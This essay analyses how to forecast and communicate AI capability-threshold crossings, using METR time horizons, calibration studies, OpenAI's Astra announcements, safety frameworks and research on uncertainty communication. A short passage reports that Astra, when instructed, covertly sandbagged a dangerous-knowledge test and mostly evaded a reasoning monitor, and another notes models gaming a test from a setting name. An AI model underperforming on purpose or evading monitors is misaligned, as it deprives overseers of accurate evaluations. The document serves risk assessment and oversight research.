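For safety, the early end of the range usually matters more than the late end. A *one-sided bound* puts the whole 5% on the early side, giving a date that the crossing should precede only one time in 20. METR's 97.5th percentile was also one-sided, though it limited the horizon on a fixed date rather than the date of reaching a fixed horizon. In the first example, Fieller's method gives a one-sided 95% bound of 0.78 years. When the standard error of the rate rises to 1.5, the bound falls only to 0.57 years, while the upper end of the two-sided interval goes from 1.82 years to infinity. So a forecaster who can't give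 a latest date may still be able to give a useful earliest date, as long as the growth rate doesn't rise.

A one-sided bound can also be scored. The forecaster gains one point for each year later the bound is set, and loses 20 points for each year the crossing comes before it. Without the reward for later dates, a forecaster could get a perfect score by saying "not before tomorrow".

### When calibration is possible

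With enough past cases, a forecaster can set the width of a range from earlier errors and doesn't have to trust any model. *Split-conformal calibration* works like this:

1. Fix a forecasting rule.
2. Apply it to n cases whose outcomes are known but which played no part in making the rule.
3. Sort the errors by size. For a 90% range, take the one with rank (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
4. Add and subtract that error from the next forecast.

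With 15 cases, the rank is 15, so the range uses the largest error. If the next case is just like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 16, so it has a 15 in 16 chance of not being the largest. The range therefore has at least 90% coverage even if the forecasting rule is poor, although a poor rule produces wide ranges.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried this on very small language models. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point and forecast when each would acquire *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Each model acquired it suddenly, between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. A simpler component, which attends to the previous word or symbol, always formed first, so Howe forecast that induction would follow 975 steps after that component appeared.

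After calibration on 15 of the models, the ranges were 300 steps wide and contained the outcome for all 15 others. Howe then froze the rule and tested it blind on new settings. The ranges contained the outcome for all 10 runs with a wider model and fewer repetitions in the data, and for 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

This is a much better test than most forecasts of AI capabilities get. But the samples are small, and even 15 hits out of 15 are compatible with a true coverage of 82%. The models also had only two layers, Howe worked alone, and the tests were preregistered in Howe's own public repository instead of with a third party.

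The rule then failed when Howe changed how the models learned. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, multiplied the delay after the alarm by 2.27, to about 2,200 steps, well beyond the frozen range's upper limit of 1,125. Halving the batch size, the amount of data per step, had a similar effect. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at about 84% of the time to emergence, and replaced the fixed delay with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the alarm. In another blind test, with a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used, emergence fell within the new range in all five runs. But for an alarm at step 5,500, the new range is 1,375 steps wide, more than four times the old width.

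The alarm could also fail. Howe built a language in which the early component was useful on its own, and trained ten models in a way that prevented induction from forming. The alarm went off in all ten. Combining the alarm with a behavioural sign of the ability removed these false alarms. Howe could find and fix the problem only because it was possible to train models that would never acquire the ability.

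Developers of leading models don't have these advantages. As Howe notes, they train each large model once, have no comparison runs in which the dangerous ability is blocked, and know of no early sign for most abilities of concern. Howe also says the experiments don't establish that the method can be used on such models.

A single past crossing is too few for the conformal rule, which needs at least nine past cases for a 90% range and at least 19 for a 95% range. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of past errors, and the only valid range is unbounded. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. Treating each doubling of the time horizon as a past crossing would not solve this, even though the ten doublings from one minute to 16 hours are just enough for a 90% range. They all belong to one history, a single new model can cross two at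 once, and growth has sped up along the way, so the next error is not equally likely to take every rank, as the rule requires.

Calibration can still help with shorter steps, such as forecasting the next model's score from the last one's, where results arrive every few months. For the first crossing of a dangerous threshold, the guarantee would hold only if that crossing resembled the earlier cases. Howe's original rule was right in 19 of 20 blind runs but failed after an ordinary change in the learning rate. The next leading model may differ from its predecessors by far more than that.

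## What do developers report when they cannot rule a threshold out?

A company with a finished model has to decide what to do with it, even when nobody can give a calibrated range. Since 2025, OpenAI has usually announced that it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and has applied the safeguards for the higher level. Its announcements contain no probabilities, and the evidence published with them ranges from none to detailed test results.

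### Biology: a precaution without an end date

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, but said in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and the company argued that several small gains could together push a model over it.

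The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology problems. It scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and below the experts' consensus answers on hands-on laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a clearer gain on ten questions that require searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that suited a model with good search tools.

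Seven outside experts also tried the model. They thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, but that novices would still need practical skills. They found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced user by months.

This evidence did not establish whether the model had crossed the threshold. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers.

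OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 the following month. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), more than a year later, the company was still treating its newest model as High in biology as a precaution. It compared Astra with experts on four tests:

| Test | Expert score used as threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
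| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. Astra is above it on the third test only because OpenAI cautiously counts refusals as correct answers, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are saturated. It says that studies in real laboratories might still change its conclusion, but the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle the question. The precaution has therefore stayed in place through several models without any result that could show whether it is needed. A developer who takes a precaution in this situation should say what result would be enough to lift it.

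For the next level up, Critical, OpenAI reversed the burden of proof. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. But OpenAI calls most of these thresholds difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On the remaining test, which involves predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and it would have exceeded a threshold of 0.500.

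Low scores are weak grounds for ruling out a capability level, and weaker still if a model can underperform on purpose without being caught. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Nothing suggests that Astra sandbagged on the biology tests, but a low score from Astra is weaker evidence than one from the previous model.

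### Cybersecurity: from "the near future" to Critical in ten months

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), OpenAI said it expected models to cross its High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future", but it gave no dates or probability.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It had one test for each skill, but all three tests were easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder. OpenAI therefore concluded that a poor result on any one test could rule High out, but that even excellent results on all three could not show that a model had reached it.

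The first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity came in February 2026, about three months after it forecast a crossing in "the near future". A crossing a year later would also have fit that phrase, so nobody can say how good the forecast was. OpenAI could just as easily have written "70% likely by the end of March 2026", which people could have scored along with later forecasts. METR's report on the same model included a number, so its forecast could be checked.

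On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of cyber capability for its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, and it published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

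Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) changed the wording to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra did meet it.

This time OpenAI published evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models turn known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

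Even these results don't settle the question, because the threshold requires working attacks on "many" hardened, critical systems and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI had to judge that a model that could break into these systems could also break into many others. That judgment requires much less extrapolation than concluding from a model's answers to virology questions that it could help a novice make a weapon.

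OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's cyber abilities in 25 days, while its doubt about biology has lasted more than a year. The cyber question was quicker to settle because evaluators can test the dangerous ability directly, by letting a model attack real software on an isolated computer. They can't do the same with a biological weapon. Yet the two announcements were worded so similarly that readers could not have told which threshold was more likely to have been crossed.

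### What the phrase leaves open

To rule out a threshold crossing, a developer needs a standard of proof, such as a probability below some level ε. Under that standard, "we cannot rule it out" means only that the probability is at least ε. If ε is 1%, the probability could be 2% or 95%.

Two companies with the same evidence can therefore make opposite announcements. If both think there is a 10% chance that their model has crossed the threshold, a company that requires the chance to be below 1% will say that it can't rule the threshold out, while one that requires it to be below 20% will say that its model doesn't reach the threshold.

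The announcement also depends on how much the developer has tested the model. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate on one type of attack, and a model fails all ten of its attempts. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%, so the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. If the same model fails all 30 attempts in a longer test, the bound drops to 9.5% and the developer can rule out a crossing.

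I think this favours using the phrase as a rule for action. A developer that must take precautions until it has excluded a crossing has a reason to test more, while one that waits for proof of a crossing can avoid acting by testing very little. In the same example, the model would need at least five successes in ten attempts to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 20%. A model with a true rate of 40%, twice the threshold, would get fewer than five about 63% of the time.

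Saying "cannot rule out" also lets a company act before its evaluation is complete. OpenAI told the public about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, while a full report would have taken weeks. But a company can give a rough probability just as quickly, and without one, outsiders cannot judge whether its precautions were proportionate.

### When precaution pays

Whether to take a precaution depends on the probability of a crossing, p, and on two amounts of money. C is the cost of the precaution, which the developer pays whether or not the model is dangerous. L is the expected loss if the model has crossed the threshold and the developer does nothing. If the precaution prevents the whole loss, it pays when

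p · L > C, or p > C / L.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose that the harm would come to $200 billion, and that a model over the threshold has a 5% chance of causing it if nobody adds safeguards. L is then $10 billion. With invented costs for three precautions, the rule gives:

| Precaution | Cost | Pays if the probability of a crossing is above |
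|---|---|---|
| Extra filters and monitoring | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Two months' delay | $500 million | 5% |
| Cancelling the model | $5 billion | 50% |

At a probability of 10%, the filters and the delay are justified, but cancelling the model isn't. So the developer can have reason to act even if it thinks a crossing is unlikely. The right value of ε is C / L, so the standard of proof differs for each precaution. OpenAI's response in August roughly fits this pattern. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules, and it kept testing.

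Real precautions prevent only part of the loss. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a precaution prevents a share e of the loss, it is worth taking when p > C / (e · L), so one that prevents half the loss needs twice the probability of one that prevents all of it. C also includes the burden on other people. For example, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work at launch.

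The rule is very sensitive to L, which nobody knows well. If L is $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the two-month delay is worth its cost only when the probability is above 50%. The result also depends on whose losses count. Even if L is $10 billion, a company that counts only the tenth of the damage it would bear itself would also delay only above 50%, and would never cancel the model. This is a strong reason to publish the probability as well as the decision. A government could then use its own estimate of the loss and see whether it would have decided differently.

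### Safety margins and late detection

The cost-loss rule assumes the developer knows about the danger in time to act. A *safety margin* is the gap between the threshold and the lower level at which the developer starts to act. It has to cover how much models improve between tests, how much they improve while the developer builds safeguards, and measurement error.

Suppose a threshold is set at a time horizon of 160 hours, and the developer tests every 90 days, needs 180 days to build its safeguards, and may be underestimating the horizon by a factor of two. If horizons double every 131 days, the combined 270 days allow 2.1 doublings and the measurement error adds one more, so the developer should start preparing when the measured horizon reaches about 19 hours. If horizons double every 89 days, it should start at about 10 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours,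 is already past that 10-hour mark. The drawback of such a wide margin is that the developer will often act months before it has to.

The margin also has to allow for tests that miss a crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a simple model of how this happens. They put all dangers on one scale and assume that evaluators estimate a model's level by the most dangerous thing any test has caught it doing. If tests cover the scale evenly, with a detection rate of k per level, the chance that they have missed the crossing of a threshold y* by the time the model has reached level y is

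exp(−k · (y − y*)).

In their example, the threshold is at level 5 and AI rises by one level per time step until it reaches level 10. The results correspond to k = 2 for dense testing, 0.5 for sparse testing and 0.1 for hardly any:

| Testing from level 5 to 6 | Testing above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
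| Sparse | Sparse | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Dense | Hardly any | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Sparse | Hardly any | About 40% | 1.3 steps |

If each level were one doubling of the time horizon, and each doubling took 131 days, a delay of 1.5 steps would be almost 200 days. The last column can mislead because it leaves out crossings that nobody detects. The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, but evaluators are about five times as likely to miss the crossing completely.

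Testing just above the threshold matters most. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the range with hardly any tests, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%. Developers are in a similar position whenever their tests saturate. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired two of the three cybersecurity tests it was using in November 2025, because models had become too good at them.

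The time between tests adds another delay. If a developer tests every three months, a threshold crossing goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, even if the test is perfect. Naver, a South Korean company, has committed to testing every three months or whenever performance has grown sixfold, but most developers give little or no detail in their frameworks about how often they will test.

Uncertainty about the pace of progress delays detection further. The estimate in this model is always at or below the true level. If evaluators build their next tests just above the estimate, they aim too low, and the error grows with each round. They would also be late to notice a sudden acceleration, because they would have placed their tests at the level they expected from the old trend. Competition between companies leaves less time and money for new tests, and this affects the tests for the most severe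 dangers first.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests slightly ahead of today's AI systems and tests at more dangerous levels. Evaluators may fall behind if they test only near today's systems, but they get no warning that systems are approaching the threshold if they test only there. This advice seems sound, but their model can't predict how late a real developer would be. It assumes a single scale of danger and no false alarms, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out detection rates from real evaluations.

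### Why developers publish so few numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

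The companies scored especially low on criteria that called for numbers. None stated the probability of severe harm it was willing to accept. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds, because most use terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past them. Seven scored 10% or less on specifying how often they would test.

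These grades measure what companies have written down, not how safe they are. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well with a clear threshold that is far too high to be useful. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write one of the 12 policies. But fine differences in scoring don't affect the finding that the numbers are missing.

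The developers have a reasonable case for relying on judgement rather than fixed cut-offs. A cut-off on one of OpenAI's retired cybersecurity tests would have become useless within ten months. OpenAI also retired a protein-design test, partly because some versions of a model had worked out from the name of a setting that each question had exactly one right answer. A company bound to a cut-off on that test would have had to act on a score it knew to be wrong.

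Anthropic has moved furthest towards relying on judgement. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, no longer relies on fixed safety levels and instead requires a "strong argument" that its models are safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that nobody knows in advance where all the limits should be, but objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a strong argument, so the policy no longer constrains the company. He adds that the new version has no threshold for cyberattacks, which was a core test at OpenAI and Google, and drops the rule requiring a new assessment after a certain growth in computing power.

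Anthropic's new policy requires a report on overall risk every three to six months, with an update when the company releases a new model. For known biological and chemical weapons, the policy applies strong protections to essentially all future models, so Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether each one has crossed the threshold. OpenAI does something similar in practice. For thresholds where the safeguards are too expensive to apply to every model, Anthropic still has to make a judgement, as it did when it called its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 uncertain.

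As Jackson and colleagues quote it, Google's cybersecurity threshold is reached if a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a measure of risk, a probability multiplied by a loss, but Google gives neither number. Stelling and colleagues note that Google's framework uses a single level for most dangers, while OpenAI's has High and Critical levels.

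Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative while allowing for uncertainty, so that people can see when a model is getting close. They propose *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each quantity depends on the quantities that lead to it. A network for phishing could combine a model's test scores with evidence about attackers and defences, and evaluators could update it when any of these change. The output is a probability, which the cost-loss rule requires. Many of the inputs would still be expert judgements, but outsiders could see which ones and try different values.

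This would also answer much of the developers' objection. A company can replace a saturated test without changing its threshold, as long as the threshold describes a real-world effect and the company publishes its probability that a model has reached it. The company would still be using judgement, but others could later check the probability it published.

A company that publishes precise thresholds currently takes a risk that companies with vaguer ones avoid. xAI included specific thresholds in a draft of its policy but removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds.

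The law may increase this incentive. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. A regulator could show fairly easily that a company had ignored a stated probability or test score, but would find it much harder to prove that the company had misjudged "meaningful uplift".

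## How should the uncertainty be put to people who must act on it?

Asking developers to publish probabilities assumes that rough numbers help readers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that giving a probability for human extinction caused by AI does more harm than good because it makes a guess look like a measurement.

### Are unreliable probabilities worth stating?

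A forecaster can defend a probability with similar past cases, a sound theory or a good track record. Car insurers have past cases, since they know how often similar drivers crash. Astronomers have cases and theory, because they can observe thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for extinction by AI. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

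Track records can't show who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never states less than 1%. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These objections apply only partly to capability thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as test scores, because forecasters can show skill at predicting them, and they don't object to companies using risk forecasts privately. Measurements of time horizons regularly provide results to check forecasts against, but there is no similar regular source of results for AI help with a biological attack. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a precisely defined milestone can mean little. For example, users of the forecasting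 site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results.

The usual reply is that a risk nobody can estimate could be high as well as low. The blogger Scott Alexander, answering the economist Tyler Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticises the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". A reader's comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same point about their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The commenter asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter would add that the policies should help if it is high.

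Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a serious argument against a law banning open models, but a much weaker one against a company protecting its own model from theft. Their argument is about who has to justify a policy, so it doesn't show that the risk is small.

An unreliable probability therefore supports neither action nor inaction by itself. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes the stronger claim that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution when the stakes are high. The cost-loss rule implies this if the possible loss is large enough.

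Alexander's advice to say 50% when you know nothing doesn't work for dates, because a first crossing can't have a 50% chance of happening in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Lohn gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

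At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. At most four sides could have one, which gives a *Plausibility* of 4/6. If asked for a probability, the person might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. All three are reasonable answers to different questions.

Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one:

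[C, N, I],

where C is the certainty that the event will happen, N the certainty that it won't, and I the ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C / (C + N). The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The illustrative case used earlier for the width of ranges shows how this works for a capability forecast. In that case, the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the threshold is one working month (167 hours), and horizons double every 131 days. If growth stays steady, the chance of a crossing within a year is 22%, allowing for uncertainty in the starting point and the growth rate. Suppose the forecaster puts only 60% trust in steady growth and claims no knowledge of what happens otherwise. Then C is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13, N is 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.47, and I is 0.40.

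| Judgement | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| A crossing within a year, full trust in the trend | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| A crossing within a year, 60% trust in the trend | 13% | 53% | 22% |

The last two rows have the same probability, so a reader who saw only that number couldn't tell how unsure the forecaster is. Belief and Plausibility show when that uncertainty affects a decision. If early work on safeguards is worthwhile above a 10% chance, Belief alone is enough to justify it, but if it is worthwhile only above 40%, the decision depends on the gap between Belief and Plausibility, which the evidence doesn't settle.

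No data can confirm the 60%, which is the method's weakness. Lohn concedes that using Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have less practice with them than with probabilities. He recommends them mainly as a clearer way to think and talk about risk.

He also shows how to combine conflicting evidence. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives a Belief of 80% in his guilt but none in his innocence, because an unreliable witness tells the court nothing. Another witness, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable, yet multiplying the two figures puts 60% of the weight on both being reliable.

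*Yager's rule* counts this conflict as ignorance, which leaves a Belief of 20% in Mustard's guilt and 15% in Plum's. *Dempster's rule* spreads the conflict proportionally over the remaining cases, which raises the figures to 50% and 37.5%. The choice of rule matters a great deal when experts disagree strongly. Lohn admits that no rule is always right and that some give paradoxical results.

It also matters what an expert means by the remainder when they give a percentage for catastrophe. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and a second assigns 20%. If the remainder represents ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 32%. If it represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the rule gives 4%.

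Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI forecasters often study the same METR chart. If two forecasters each drew a Belief of 30% from it and assigned the other 70% to ignorance, the rules would give a combined Belief of 51%, even though the second forecaster had added no new evidence. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, a kind of averaging that would leave the Belief at 30%.

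He advises officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions would also help with company announcements. "We cannot rule it out" is a statement about Plausibility, while "we have no definitive evidence" is about Belief. OpenAI said roughly both about ChatGPT agent and biology, which left readers with very little idea where between the two the company would put the probability.

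### How readers understand words and numbers

Most experiments on how people read expert forecasts concern subjects other than AI, especially the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives words such as "likely" fixed meanings and prints the scale in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as intended. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

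On the scale, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Only 3% of volunteers who didn't see the scale gave a range entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who could open it with one click.

A larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. One group saw the sentences and the scale, and the other also saw the numerical meaning beside each word. In a paper for an IPCC meeting, Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that matched the official meaning, from almost 11,000 responses:

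| Phrase | Official meaning | Match with separate scale | Match with numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |

Putting numbers beside the words helped most with the extreme phrases, though more than half of the estimates still missed the official meaning. People read all four phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" in one sentence to mean around 70%. A developer that calls a crossing "very likely" could therefore give readers a milder warning than it intended.

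Experts disagree about these words too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. This may be because a 10% chance of an avalanche already seems high. AI evaluators could easily use "likely" in the same way when describing the risk of a catastrophe.

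Even official scales define the same words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% on the American intelligence scale that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), but below 10% on the IPCC's.

Giving a probability as a number doesn't prevent every misunderstanding, because people can still disagree about whether it is high. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would use that label only for a probability about a thousand times smaller.

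### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Developers might fear that a wide range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, people read a figure on a subject such as British unemployment. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

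On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The drop for the range was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all four experiments, trust in the figure fell by 0.15 standard deviations with a range and 0.55 with the caveat. The caveat also slightly lowered trust in the people behind the figure, while the range had no clear effect on it.

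van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain, but had no detectable effect on trust in the rate or in the statisticians.

Those figures describe the present, but a threshold forecast is about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 2,309 people in Britain either an estimate of current daily COVID-19 deaths or a projection for the following week. Ranges again had no significant effect on trust in the number, but the verbal caveat lowered that trust. The results were similar for the estimate and the projection.

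Some readers may keep trusting a forecast that comes with a range because they take little notice of the range. When people were shown a COVID-19 projection of 591 deaths a day, those who also saw the range of 371 to 1,081 rated the projection no more uncertain than those who didn't. In an earlier experiment, doubling the width of the range also made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. A developer should therefore explain what the width means for a decision, for example that a crossing at the early end of the range would leave the developer too little time to build safeguards.

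None of these experiments used AI forecasts, and they measured the public's opinions rather than officials' actions. The safest conclusion for AI is that a numerical range probably reduces trust less than a vague caveat does.

### What climate science and food safety do

The IPCC separates *likelihood*, the probability of an outcome, from *confidence*, which describes how good the evidence is and how well experts agree. Its five confidence levels, from very low to very high, don't correspond to probabilities. American climate scientists also use both terms. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes their finding that more extreme heat is "virtually certain" as the world warms, with "high confidence".

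Under this scheme, the illustrative crossing within a year would be reported as "unlikely (22%), low confidence". Low confidence means that this 22% rests on much less evidence than a 22% chance of rain from a tested weather model, not that the true probability is lower. The word "unlikely" could reassure people too much, because with the invented costs in the previous section, a two-month delay was worthwhile at any probability above 5%.

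"Low confidence" also leaves readers to guess what is wrong with the evidence. Assessors at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) instead put as many sources of uncertainty as they can into a numerical range, then list the ones they had to leave out. Readers can then see that the range holds only under certain assumptions about those sources. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* uses an adapted version of the IPCC's likelihood scale, but notes that researchers agree in criticising the use of likelihood terms without numbers.

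EFSA's rule suits threshold forecasts better because the largest uncertainties are often the ones a calculation can't include. But a bare list gives minor and major gaps the same prominence. A forecaster can reduce this problem by roughly estimating each item's effect where possible.

Verbal caveats lowered trust in the experiments, but that result may not apply to lists like EFSA's. The caveats said only that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, while EFSA's list names specific gaps. Van der Bles and colleagues leave the effect of information about the quality of the evidence to future research. Even if such lists did lower trust, some loss would be justified, because readers should rely less on a forecast that leaves out a possible trend break.

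### A model statement

Here is how a developer or evaluator could report the illustrative forecast, with an invented date for today's measurement:

> This forecast, dated 1 January 2027, is for the first public model with a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours (one working month) on software tasks, counting cheating as failure. The best public model now has an estimated horizon of 16 hours (95% interval: 6 to 41 hours). If companies keep releasing models and horizons keep doubling about every 131 days, the crossing will come around March 2028 (95% interval: September 2027 to October 2028), with a 22% chance that it comes before January 2028. If average growth is up to 1.5 times faster or slower, the crossing could come at any time from June 2027 to July 2029. Planners should use this wider range, which has no percentage attached because past data don't show how likely such a change is.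 The central date moves to January 2028 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, or to May 2028 if each takes 10% more. If growth levels off below 167 hours, there will be no crossing. The 167-hour threshold and the limit of 1.5 are judgements. If danger begins at 40 hours, the central date is June 2027, and today's best model might already be past the threshold. If it begins at 2,000 hours, the date is July 2029. The ranges above leave out errors in the human task times, which could delay the crossing by about two months, and models used only inside companies, which could bring it forward by about as much. They also leave out the scatter of single models around the trend and deliberate underperformance in tests, whose possible effects are of unknown size. The forecast will move earlier if a model has a measured horizon above 67 hours by 1 July 2027, and later if the best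 model is still below 30 hours then. This check requires a test suite with much longer tasks than today's.

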